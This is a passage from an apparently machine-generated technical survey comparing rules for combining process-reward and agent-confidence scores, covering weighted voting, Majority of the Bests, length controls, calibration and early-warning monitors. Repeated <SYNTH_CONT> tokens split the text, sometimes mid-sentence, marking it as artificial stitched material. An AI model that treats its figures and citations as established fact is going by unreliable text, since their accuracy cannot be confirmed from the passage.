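Using one weighting function for all problems requires scores that are comparable across problems, but the ideal function varied widely between problems. For most PRMs, the estimates of q were also off by more than 0.2 on average. This probably explains why the density estimate usually did worse than the simpler rules. In a simulation where scores followed the same distributions for every problem, the density estimate did best, with 57.1% compared with 55.8% for log-odds weights.

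For strong reasoning models, weighting votes by PRM scores may add little to a majority vote. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to weight votes among 64 reasoning traces. Across two generators and three benchmarks, this changed accuracy by −0.7 to +2.5 points. A small scorer that used the generator's internal activations gained 1.1 to 6.7 points on the same traces, so there was room to improve on the majority vote.

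### Hybrid votes

*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) combines votes and scores in two other ways, both using the minimum step score.

The hybrid majority reward vote returns the most common answer if at least half of the candidates share it, and otherwise uses best-of-N selection. The weighted reward-frequency vote takes each answer's average score and number of votes, rescales both so that the highest value is 1 and the lowest is 0, and averages the two.

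Rescaling discards the size of the gap when there are only two answers. In the geometry problem, the wrong answer gets 1 for its score and 0 for its votes, and the right answer gets the reverse, so they tie. Adding a bad third answer can decide which of the first two wins. If a fifth candidate gave a third answer and scored 0.05, the right answer would win by 0.875 to 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested three PRMs on 500 MATH and 400 GSM-Plus problems, with up to 128 candidates each. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator, both hybrids beat majority voting and best-of-N for every PRM, and the reward-frequency vote was usually the more reliable hybrid. The results are published as graphs without exact figures and don't include a plain weighted vote, so they don't show whether the more complicated formulas are worthwhile.

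With GPT-4o as the generator, the hybrids were no better than the PRM alone in two of the three GSM-Plus settings. Majority voting was much worse than the PRM there, so the vote counts added poor information.

Selection mattered for only a minority of the MATH problems, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct got more than half of them right in all 128 attempts and about 100 wrong every time. On the rest, majority voting was reliable when more than 60 attempts were correct but often failed when fewer than 20 were. The PRM could still identify the correct answer in some of those cases.

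### Majority of the Bests

Best-of-N selection depends partly on luck, because another sample of N candidates might produce a different winner. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) estimates which answer would win most often. It draws m candidates at random from the existing pool, with replacement, and records the answer of the highest-scoring one. After many repetitions, it returns the answer recorded most often.

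Each draw has to be smaller than the pool. If m = N, the top candidate appears in about 63% of the draws and wins every draw it appears in, so the method returns the best-of-N answer. Rakhsha and colleagues set m to about √N or choose it automatically.

The repeated draws amount to a weighted vote based on rank. If j = 1 is the lowest-scoring candidate and j = N the highest, candidate j wins a draw with probability

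(j ÷ N)^m − ((j − 1) ÷ N)^m.

Setting m = 1 gives majority voting, and a very large m gives best-of-N. With N = 128 and m = 11, the top candidate has 8% of the vote and the top ten together have 59%. Because only ranks matter, step rules that rank the candidates identically give the same result. However, the method can't distinguish the geometry problem from the counting problem. With m = 2, the top candidate in each has 7/16 of the vote and loses to the other three combined, which is the right outcome only for the geometry problem.

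Rakhsha and colleagues tested three generators, two reward models and five benchmarks, with 128 candidates per problem. They report improvements over best-of-N in 25 of the 30 settings. Their tables show 23 gains, two ties and five losses for the version that chooses m automatically. All the ties and losses were on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

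On MATH-500, Majority of the Bests beat best-of-N by an average of 6.6 points but plain weighted voting by only 1.4, so most of the gain came from voting itself. Its advantage over plain weighted voting was much larger when the reward model's scores were unsuitable as weights. With Llama-3.1-8B and the GRM reward model on CommonsenseQA, plain weighted voting got 36.4%, majority voting 75.8% and Majority of the Bests 78.5%. Negative rewards are a likely cause, because summing them penalizes an answer for being common. Negative weights help only if scores below zero are evidence against an answer and scores above zero are not.

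Majority of the Bests lowers accuracy on a problem when the answer best-of-N is most likely to return is wrong. If best-of-N would return the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, Majority of the Bests will almost always return the wrong one. Both reward models in the experiments scored whole answers, so the experiments don't compare rules for combining step scores.

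### When voting isn't possible

All these methods work only when different candidates can give the same final answer. Two essays or proofs are almost never identical, so each would receive one vote. Majority voting would then end in a tie, and a plain weighted vote would return the highest-scoring candidate, as best-of-N does. The only aggregation rule affecting the selection would be the one that combines scores within a trajectory.

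Code has the same problem, since two correct programs can look different. Running the candidate programs on the same inputs and grouping them by output can make voting possible, but this requires suitable inputs. An agent that edits files or changes a database often leaves no short answer to compare.

Voting is still possible when agents search for a fact. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested this with eight runs per question by the search agent Tongyi-DeepResearch. It used one score for how well the retrieved documents supported a run and another, from DeepConf, for the model's confidence.

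| Score | Picking one run | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Support from documents | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| Confidence | 60.7% | 70.0% |

A single run was right 59.2% of the time, and a majority vote was right 67.3% of the time. Using the better score instead of the worse one raised accuracy by 8.6 points when picking one run but only 4.0 points in a vote, so a poor score is likely to do more harm on tasks where voting isn't possible.

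## Aggregation for judging whether a single run succeeded

A user with only one agent run needs a score that predicts whether the run succeeded and is comparable across tasks. Most studies of aggregation rules for this purpose use agents that shop, search the web or write code. These studies usually score each step by the agent's confidence instead of using a PRM.

### How confidence differs from a reward

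Confidence comes from the agent itself, unlike a PRM's scores. It can be a number the agent writes after each action, a summary of its token probabilities, or a measure of how much several continuations from the same point disagree.

The meaning of a stated confidence depends on the prompt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent states its confidence that its next action brings the task closer to completion. This is neither a correctness score nor a value score. A sensible first search might deserve 0.95 even if the task will probably fail. But the final action is often to submit the result, and the agent can then consider the whole run, so its last confidence is much like a last value score.

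Aggregation rules are computed the same way for rewards and confidence, but a rule that works well for PRM scores may not work for confidence. The agent that makes a mistake also rates it, so its confidence may stay high where a separate PRM would give a low score.

### Last, mean and minimum confidence

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the last, mean and minimum stated confidence on the benchmarks ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text, and WebShop, which simulates an online store. (This Zhang is not the first author of the Qwen team's study.)

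The table gives the expected calibration error for three of the seven agents tested. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions. UAM also keeps its earlier confidences and explanations in its history, and AUQ adds a round of reflection whenever confidence is low.

| Agent | ALFWorld: last | ALFWorld: mean | ALFWorld: minimum | WebShop: last | WebShop: mean | WebShop: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
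| ReAct | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 | 0.335 | 0.342 | 0.329 |
| UAM | 0.109 | 0.160 | 0.104 | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.138 |
| AUQ | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.093 | 0.188 | 0.215 | 0.210 |

The minimum confidence had the lowest error for six of the seven agents on ALFWorld but for only three on WebShop, where the last confidence was best for three others.

A low calibration error doesn't show that the minimum is good at identifying failed runs. Agents tend to overstate their confidence, and the minimum is never higher than the other two scores, so it reduces the overestimate automatically. Subtracting a constant from each run's last score could have a similar effect without changing how the runs rank.

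For ranking, the last score did better than the mean. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites ALFWorld AUROCs from the same study of 0.913 for the last confidence and 0.783 for the mean. However, the mean had the lower calibration error for five of the seven agents there.

### The best rule varies by task and prompt

Matsnev compared four aggregation rules using five language models, three ways of prompting for confidence and about 100 tasks per benchmark. In ReAct+UE, the agent states its confidence at each step, but the confidence is left out of the agent's history. UAM keeps it in the history. In the third method, Matsnev's own, the agent also states how incomplete the user's request is. The REAL benchmark consists of tasks on simulated copies of real websites.

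The table shows AUROC for GPT-5.1, with the best of the four rules in bold. The last two columns are controls that don't use the agent's confidence.

| Benchmark and method | Last | Mean | Minimum | Product | Product of random numbers | 1 ÷ number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, ReAct+UE | **0.861** | 0.783 | 0.775 | 0.781 | 0.712 | 0.735 |
| WebShop, UAM | 0.811 | **0.856** | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.792 | 0.827 |
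| WebShop, Matsnev | **0.902** | 0.873 | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| ALFWorld, ReAct+UE | 0.849 | 0.645 | 0.712 | **0.909** | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| ALFWorld, UAM | 0.949 | 0.759 | 0.749 | **0.962** | 0.944 | 0.976 |
| ALFWorld, Matsnev | **0.940** | 0.639 | 0.616 | 0.900 | 0.940 | 0.991 |
| REAL, ReAct+UE | 0.424 | 0.526 | **0.564** | 0.503 | 0.540 | 0.529 |
| REAL, UAM | 0.705 | **0.732** | 0.661 | 0.455 | 0.395 | 0.375 |
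| REAL, Matsnev | 0.733 | **0.857** | 0.810 | 0.657 | 0.521 | 0.514 |

With so few tasks, an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so many of the small differences could be chance. On ALFWorld, the last confidence gave an AUROC 0.19 to 0.30 higher than the mean did with every prompting method, and those gaps are too large to be chance. On REAL, the mean gave the higher AUROC each time.

Matsnev calls the aggregation rule a hidden hyperparameter because changing it can change which confidence method looks better. On REAL, for example, UAM beats ReAct+UE by 0.28 when each run is judged by its last score, but loses by 0.05 when the scores are multiplied together.

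### Random confidences can predict failure

For the first control, Matsnev replaced every stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, kept the number of steps the same and took the product again. He averaged the results over 50 repetitions. On ALFWorld, the random numbers did better than the real confidences for two of the three methods. For the second control, he scored each run as 1 divided by its number of steps. On ALFWorld, this score beat all four rules with every method.

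This happens because failed ALFWorld runs are usually longer. If an agent states a confidence of 0.9 at every step, the product is 0.35 for a 10-step run and 0.015 for a 40-step run. The product would therefore separate short successes from long failures perfectly, even though the confidences carry no information.

Random step scores have the same effect. If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, −log U averages 1, so the negative log of the product of T such scores averages T, which makes it a noisy count of the steps. The next table gives the chance that a 10-step run scores higher than a 20-step run when all step scores are random.

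| Rule | Chance that the shorter run scores higher |
|---|---|
| Last | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 |
| Minimum | 0.67 |
| Product | 0.97 |

The minimum also favors short runs, so a study that finds it useful should run the same control.

Matsnev defines his product rule as the geometric mean, (c₁ × … × c_T)^(1/T), which barely depends on length. This points to a problem in the paper, because geometric means of random numbers could not have reached an AUROC of 0.92 on ALFWorld.

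The results for real confidences don't fit a geometric mean either. The geometric mean of a run's confidences lies between their minimum and their arithmetic mean, so its squared error can't exceed the larger of those two squared errors. Its Brier score, which is the average squared error over runs, therefore can't exceed the sum of the Brier scores for the minimum and the arithmetic mean. For DeepSeek-v3.2-exp with ReAct+UE on ALFWorld, that sum is 0.34, but the reported Brier score for the product is 0.55. The experiments must have used the plain product there, and probably throughout, so they aren't evidence against the geometric mean.

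### Why these studies need a length control

The random-score control shows how much of a result the formula would produce from length alone, and the step-count control shows how well a user could predict success without asking for confidence.

The last confidence needs the second control too, although its formula ignores length. Matsnev's prompts for WebShop and REAL tell the agent which step it is on, so an agent may state lower confidence just because it has taken many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the step number. Confidence didn't consistently do better than the baseline across four models and runs of up to 50 steps.

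Length can be evidence of failure, and a user may reasonably rely on it, but the step count measures length more directly than a product of confidences does. The relationship between length and failure can also differ between tasks. In the UAM runs on REAL, the step-count score had an AUROC of 0.375, which means that successful runs tended to be longer.

Step limits can exaggerate the effect. If a benchmark counts every run that reaches the limit as a failure, the step count alone is enough to identify those failures. A stricter test would leave those runs out, or check whether confidence separates success from failure among runs of similar length.

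### Good rankings with poor probabilities

The product can rank runs almost perfectly and still be a poor estimate of the probability of success. With DeepSeek-v3.2-exp and ReAct+UE on ALFWorld, it had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.879 for the last confidence. But its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.548, compared with 0.158 for the last confidence. Predicting the overall success rate of 72.9% for every run would have scored 0.198. The product was too low even for most of the successful runs.

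On WebShop, the product's tendency to give scores near zero can look like good calibration. GPT-OSS-120B with UAM succeeded on only 7.8% of tasks there, so scores near zero were close to the actual success rate, and the product's calibration error was just 0.042.

A user can correct poor calibration by using past runs with known outcomes to fit an increasing function that converts scores into success rates, but no such function can fix a score that ranks runs badly.

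### Final confidence in research tasks

Li and colleagues tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The agents used five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were tested on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh and text questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

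The confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. On completed runs, it did at least as well as the mean, minimum or maximum over all steps, and the mean over the last three or five steps.

One successful BrowseComp run suggests why. The agent had to find a former headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then ended at 95% after it found the right person. Using the minimum or the mean lowers this run's score because of searches that the agent had already abandoned.

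Li and colleagues detected these changes of direction from phrases like "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last change and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. The change of direction may not be the only reason for the increase, since the later steps are also closer to the end of the run.

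The best rule also depended on the signal. The last step's value most often worked best for perplexity, which measures how improbable the agent's tokens were, while the maximum over all steps most often worked best for entropy. Neither signal performed as well as stated confidence in most settings.

The AUROC of 0.85 is calculated over runs from different questions, so part of it may come from separating easy questions from hard ones, as in the earlier two-problem example. It therefore doesn't show how well confidence would choose among the eight runs for one question. The main results also don't include a step-count baseline.

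### Token probabilities are less stable

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested token probabilities on agents that use tools over several turns. One of its scores, sequence probability, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an action. The paper then combined the scores across turns by taking the first, mean, minimum or last value.

With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom customer-service tasks, the mean had an AUROC of 0.725, the minimum 0.50, the last turn 0.42 and the first turn 0.228. The smaller of the two outcome groups had only 23 runs, but the gap of about 0.5 between the mean and the first turn is still too large to be due to chance. It is one of the most extreme results among many comparisons, so it shows how much the aggregation rule can matter but is not typical.

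An AUROC of 0.228 means that failed runs usually had higher first-turn scores than successful ones. One possible reason is that sequence probability falls with the number of tokens. The first action is usually a message to the user, so a low score may just reflect a long opening message.

The instability appeared in other cases too. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, and for 21 of those the whole 95% interval was below 0.5. With GPT-4o-mini, the minimum of another score, the average token probability, had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks. A user couldn't safely apply a rule from one kind of customer service to another without testing it first.

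One can avoid aggregation by showing the model the transcript and asking whether the run succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan took the best score of each type for every combination of model and dataset, and these averaged 0.69 for asking the model and 0.63 for token probabilities. Taking the best score gave token probabilities an advantage, because they had many more variants to choose from.

### Coding runs favor the mean

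*GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measures uncertainty by sampling several lines of reasoning at every turn and merging equivalent steps into a graph. A more complex graph indicates greater uncertainty, so high scores predict failure. The mean of the highest 25% of uncertainty scores therefore corresponds to the mean of the lowest 25% of confidence scores.

They tested six rules on two sets of coding tasks. SWE-bench has real software problems that take about 40 turns each, and InterCode has shorter tasks limited to 10 turns. The table gives plain averages of the AUROCs they report for two model families, over two SWE-bench and three InterCode benchmarks.

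| Rule | SWE-bench | InterCode |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Last turn | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| First 25% of turns | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Last 25% of turns | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Most uncertain 25% of turns | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| All turns | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The last turn did worse here than the mean of all turns, whereas it did better on research tasks. The most uncertain turns were nearly as informative as all turns together, wherever they occurred. Liang and colleagues don't report a length-only baseline, but neither of the two best rules automatically rises or falls with length, as the product does.

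The difference from research tasks could come from the signal rather than the task. A confidence stated at the last step can reflect the whole run, while the GRUET score for that turn measures only how much the agent's next lines of reasoning diverge. The final turn of a coding run may do little more than submit the finished code.

Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, compare task types better because they applied the same signals to 15 environments. They tested the last, mean and maximum uncertainty across a run's steps. On average, the last step's uncertainty worked best for retrieval and interactive tasks, and the mean for coding. They suggest that the last step of a retrieval or interactive task reflects the final solution, while coding involves repeated revisions and every step affects the result.

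Matsnev's results fit this pattern only partly. All three of his benchmarks are interactive. The last confidence clearly beat the mean on ALFWorld, but the mean was ahead on REAL. The type of task is therefore a reasonable basis for a first guess about which rule will work better, but it doesn't replace testing the rules on the task at hand.

### Comparing confidence with the step count

Vazhentsev and colleagues included a step-count baseline, which many other studies lack. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the success rate rises as a user discards the most uncertain runs, up to half of them. A score of 0 means the method does no better than discarding runs at random, and 1 is perfect.

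The table gives average ratios. For stated confidence and the token measures, it uses the last step for retrieval and interactive tasks and the mean for coding tasks.

| Score | Retrieval | Coding | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.396 | 0.121 | 0.336 |
| Sequence probability | 0.259 | 0.293 | 0.182 |
| Self-certainty | 0.380 | 0.195 | 0.210 |
| Stated confidence | 0.479 | 0.197 | 0.147 |
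| Structured Bayesian Fusion | 0.515 | 0.306 | 0.526 |

On interactive tasks, the step count beat all three confidence measures. The analysis excluded runs stopped by a step limit, so timeouts can't explain this. On coding tasks, the step count was the weakest of the five scores, and confidence clearly added information.

Structured Bayesian Fusion, the team's own method, learns from past runs how strongly each kind of evidence predicts success, rather than relying on a single fixed rule. It then adds the contributions from the number of steps, the earlier steps and the final step. It also uses simple checks, such as whether a tool call worked. Leaving out the final-step evidence reduced the ratio by 0.153 on average, more than removing any other part of the method.

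Adding evidence over many steps can exaggerate it, because an agent's confidence at one step resembles its confidence at the next. Suppose each pair of the K earlier scores has a correlation of ρ, and the scores follow normal distributions that differ only in their mean between successful and failed runs. Treating the steps as independent then overstates their combined evidence by a factor of

1 + (K − 1) × ρ.

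With 20 steps and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the 20 scores contain only as much evidence as three independent ones. A plain product or sum doesn't account for this overlap. The mean doesn't inflate as steps are added, but it gives the final step no more weight than any other.

The learned method needs labeled runs from a similar setting. Its advantage disappeared when Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on ALFWorld and tested it on coding tasks, or the reverse. All the supervised methods then ranked runs little better than chance.

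### Warning before the run ends

A score that works on finished runs may be of little use for stopping a bad run early. In the research tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.60 halfway through, compared with 0.85 at the end. At 90% of the run it was still below 0.70. Changing the aggregation rule hardly helped, since the best alternative, the minimum so far, reached 0.62 halfway through. Classifiers that combined five uncertainty measures did no better than confidence alone.

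These figures probably overstate how well early warning works. Li and colleagues define progress as a share of the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still working. A live monitor would have only the number of steps taken so far.

Li and colleagues also tested a monitor that would flag every run with a confidence below 0.8. Among the runs flagged halfway through, 68% eventually failed, hardly more than the 62% failure rate across all runs. At the end, 95% of the flagged runs had failed, but the monitor caught fewer than half of all failures.

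Calibration improved less than ranking. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded, and the calibration error was 0.46. By the end, the calibration error had fallen to 0.34. A final confidence of 80% is therefore useful for ranking a run, but it doesn't mean the run has an 80% chance of success.

Pooling confidence scores from different points in a run can hide calibration errors. Suppose agents state a confidence of 0.5 at both step 10 and step 40, but the true success rates are 0.7 and 0.3. If both groups are the same size, the pooled calibration error is zero, even though the scores are off by 0.2 at each step. Lin and colleagues found that pooled results had concealed overconfidence late in runs, so they recommend measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint.

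Early warning worked better for coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that commands have lasting effects on files, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a failed web search. Agents also changed direction less often on these tasks. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

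The GRUET results are less encouraging for very early warnings. The first turn alone had an AUROC of 0.57 on SWE-bench, close to chance. Across all tests it scored 0.66, against 0.75 for the all-turn mean, though Liang and colleagues call the two comparable. Its main advantage is that it requires extra samples at only one turn.

For research tasks, judging confidence at the end of a run also worked better than judging it along the way. Li and colleagues compared an agent that paused to reflect whenever its confidence fell below 0.8 with one that finished the run and started again if its final confidence was below 0.9. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks. Restarting works when the agent only reads web pages, but an agent that has already placed an order or changed a database may not be able to start again from the same point.

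## Studies that test selection and uncertainty on the same scores

The agent results can't be compared directly with the earlier selection results because the models, tasks and kinds of score all differ. Testing whether the best aggregation rule depends on what the scores are used for requires applying several rules to the same scores and measuring both selection accuracy and how well each rule predicts success, which very few studies do.

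### Six rules on 23 mathematics tests

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared six aggregation rules on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight candidate solutions per problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored the steps. The paper is mainly about tree search, in which a PRM guides the model as it generates a solution, but the appendix reports each rule's selection accuracy and the correlation between that rule's scores and correctness.

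| Rule | Best-of-8 accuracy | Tests where it was most accurate | Average correlation | Tests where its correlation was highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 72.7% | 14 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Minimum | 72.2% | 11 | 0.52 | 14 |
| Mean | 72.1% | 9 | 0.48 | 5 |
| Product | 72.0% | 12 | 0.46 | 2 |
| Maximum | 68.8% | 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Sum | 67.6% | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The third column compares only these six rules and includes ties. The correlations are plain averages over the 23 tests. The paper's own overall figures differ, but the order of the rules is the same.

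The sum and the maximum did badly on both measures, and selecting by either was less accurate than majority voting (71.4%). Among the other four rules, the minimum had the highest correlation but selecting by the last score was the most accurate, so the best rule seems to depend on whether the scores are used for selection or for uncertainty.

### Ties and very small tests

In selection, the last score and the product each lead the minimum by only one test, which is no evidence that either is a better rule. In the paper's count of best results, the last score and the product have five tests each and the minimum has four. That count covers 16 methods, including tree search, and adds up to 33 for 23 tests because it often credits more than one method for a tie, but it leaves out some tied methods. Crediting every tie in the published accuracies gives the last score and the product six tests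 each and the minimum five. The product shares all five of the minimum's tests, and its sixth is TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables, where it scored 96.9% and the minimum 96.4%. The last score was the sole winner on only one of its six.

When only the six rules are compared, two or more tie for first place on 12 of the 23 tests. Of the other 11 tests, the last score is best on seven, the product on two, and the minimum and the mean on one each.

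The last score's half-point lead over the minimum comes from one test of 14 problems from the 2024 Chinese college entrance exam. Selecting by the last score gave ten correct answers, and selecting by the minimum gave eight. Because the average weights all tests equally, those two problems add 0.6 points to the lead. Without this test, the minimum is 0.1 points ahead. Cinquin and colleagues found no significant difference between the last score and the mean, minimum or product (p-values from 0.41 to 0.71).

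The evidence for the last score is slightly stronger in the larger tests. On the 5,000 MATH problems, the last score was 0.7 points ahead of the minimum and 0.9 ahead of the product. If exactly one of the two rules being compared picks a correct answer on 10% of the problems, the standard error of each gap is 0.45 points, so these gaps are weak evidence at most.

The Qwen team had tested the same PRM with the same generator and pool size, and found that the product beat the last score by 1.5 points on seven benchmarks. Cinquin and colleagues also used six of those benchmarks, where they found that the last score beat the product by 0.9 points. Each team sampled its own candidates, and their settings may have differed. The better rule can therefore change between experiments even when the PRM and generator are the same.

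### Why a higher correlation may not improve selection

The correlation in this study is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between a score and an outcome coded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

correlation = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √(p × (1 − p)),

where M₁ and M₀ are the average scores of right and wrong solutions, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of right solutions.

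Unlike AUROC, the correlation depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose four solutions have five steps each. The two correct solutions have geometric means of 0.95 and 0.60, and the two wrong ones have 0.55 and 0.50. The geometric mean and the product both rank the correct solutions above the wrong ones, so each has an AUROC of 1. But the correlation is 0.71 for the geometric mean and 0.62 for the product, because the product pushes three of the four scores close to zero. The product's lower correlations in the table may partly reflect this effect.

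Like a pooled AUROC, the correlation can also be high just because a rule separates easy problems from hard ones.

In a test-by-test comparison of the minimum and the last score, the correlation did little to predict which rule selected more accurately. The minimum had the higher correlation on 18 of the 23 tests. If each rule were equally likely to have the higher correlation, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The last score was more accurate on nine tests and the minimum on eight, with six ties. On the 17 tests without a tie, the rule with the higher correlation was more accurate eight times, about as often as expected by chance.

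One possible reason is that the minimum uses information from early steps. Step scores near the end of a solution had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness, compared with 0.37 for scores ten steps earlier. If early scores mostly reflect how hard the problem is, they would raise the pooled correlation without improving selection. Calculating AUROC separately for each problem could test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report it.

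### All tokens or only the last ten

The other direct comparison uses diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right. They start with masked positions and fill in several at a time, so the probability of an answer isn't a simple product of next-token probabilities. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, feed the finished text back into the model and measure the probability it assigns to each token already there. Their score, DiSE, averages the log probabilities over a chosen set of tokens U:

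DiSE = (sum of log p(xᵢ | X) over the tokens in U) ÷ (number of tokens in U),

where X is the problem followed by the answer. The set U can contain all tokens or only the last ten before the end-of-text markers, which usually include the final answer. The comparison is therefore similar to comparing the mean over a whole trajectory with the mean over its end.

Two 8-billion-parameter models, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, generated five answers per question at each of three lengths. The tests included SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows averages over the two models and three lengths.

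| Test | AUROC: all tokens | AUROC: last ten | Best-of-5 accuracy: all tokens | Best-of-5 accuracy: last ten | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.654 | 0.565 | 28.6% | 26.4% | 18.5% |
| GSM8K | 0.575 | 0.629 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 75.2% |
| MATH-500 | 0.533 | 0.590 | 32.7% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| SVAMP | 0.590 | 0.673 | 86.7% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

On all four tests, the token set with the higher AUROC also gave more accurate selection. The same was true in 19 of the 24 individual combinations of model, test and length. Accuracy was tied in three, and the set with the higher AUROC was less accurate in the other two. In one of those two, the AUROCs differ by only 0.001, and in the other, the accuracies differ by only one problem in 300.

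Using all tokens was better than using the last ten only on Countdown. The answer there is a calculation that may be longer than ten tokens, so the last ten might not include the mistake.

Zhong and colleagues also scored the same answers with three other methods. Two of these methods masked random tokens and measured how well the model restored them, one using a single random mask and the other using 32. The third used the probabilities that an ordinary Llama model gave to the text. Ranking these methods and DiSE by average AUROC gives nearly the same order as ranking them by selection accuracy. Only the 32-mask method and the Llama method change places, and their AUROCs differ by just 0.005.

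### Where the two uses agree

In both studies, when two aggregation rules differed widely in performance, the same rule was better at both selecting answers and predicting correctness. The sum and the maximum were poor at both, and the token set that was better for one use was almost always better for the other.

Neither study found an aggregation rule that was clearly better for selection and clearly worse for uncertainty, or the reverse. The only sign of a difference between the two uses was in how the minimum compared with the last score. With the Qwen PRM, the minimum correlated better with correctness, but neither rule was clearly more accurate for selection.

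Neither study shows which rule gives the most accurate probabilities, because neither measured calibration separately for each rule. This omission could matter most for the product rule, which ranked some agent runs very well in Matsnev's experiments but badly underestimated their chance of success.

### Using calibrated scores to set the number of samples

Calibration becomes important when a score has to determine how many candidates to generate. Park and colleagues solve the pass@N formula for N. If each candidate is independently right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right reaches a target C when

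N ≥ log(1 − C) ÷ log(1 − p).

A 99% chance of including at least one right answer (C = 0.99) takes 7 candidates if each has a 50% chance of being right (p = 0.5), and 44 if p = 0.1. If a PRM estimates p as 0.5 when it is really 0.1, the 7 candidates include a right answer only 52% of the time.

To get better estimates of p, they fine-tune the PRM on 500 MATH training problems. A language model writes eight solutions to each problem, then eight completions from each intermediate point. The share of right completions is the training target. The PRM learns to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate instead of a single value. For a quantile β, the loss is

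- β × (target − prediction) if the prediction is too low
- (1 − β) × (prediction − target) if it is too high.

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The PRM therefore learns a conservative estimate that the true success rate should exceed about 90% of the time.

For best-of-N selection, the calibrated PRM is given only the problem, before any steps exist, so setting N requires no aggregation over steps. Its 10% estimate sets N, up to a maximum of 64. The original PRM then ranks the candidates by its output for the complete trajectory, which corresponds to the last score. The paper doesn't test other aggregation rules for ranking.

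The table shows averages over six generators, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Method | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: share of 64 samples used | AIME 2024–25: accuracy | AIME 2024–25: share of 64 samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60.3% | 2% | 7.2% | 2% |
| Fixed N of 64 | 73.8% | 100% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Adaptive N, original scores | 60.4% | 2% | 7.4% | 2% |
| Adaptive N, calibrated scores | 72.3% | 36% | 11.5% | 96% |

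The original PRM was so overconfident that the method sampled barely more than one candidate per problem. With calibrated scores, the method used almost two-thirds fewer samples on MATH-500 and lost 1.5 points of accuracy. It barely reduced the number of samples on the much harder AIME problems, which is the right behavior when the chance of success is low.

The 99% target applies only if the PRM always recognizes a correct answer. In practice, the original PRM's ranking errors limit accuracy, no matter how well calibrated the estimate of p is.

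Fine-tuning greatly reduced expected calibration error, for example from 0.51 to 0.07 on AIME problems with one generator. But on MATH-500, calibration got worse for two of the six generators under a version of the measure that weights all bins equally.

The experiments also show that a well-calibrated PRM can select poorly, though this comparison is between PRMs rather than aggregation rules. Park and colleagues describe ReasonEval-7B as already fairly well calibrated before fine-tuning. Yet when it chose among 64 MATH-500 solutions from R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 75.6% for a single answer. The poorly calibrated Qwen PRM reached 86.4% with the same generator.

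### A reliability estimate for every step

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduces BetaPRM, which gives two numbers for each step. One, μ, is the estimated chance of reaching a right answer. The other, κ, measures how certain that estimate is. Together they define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

σ = √(μ × (1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1)).

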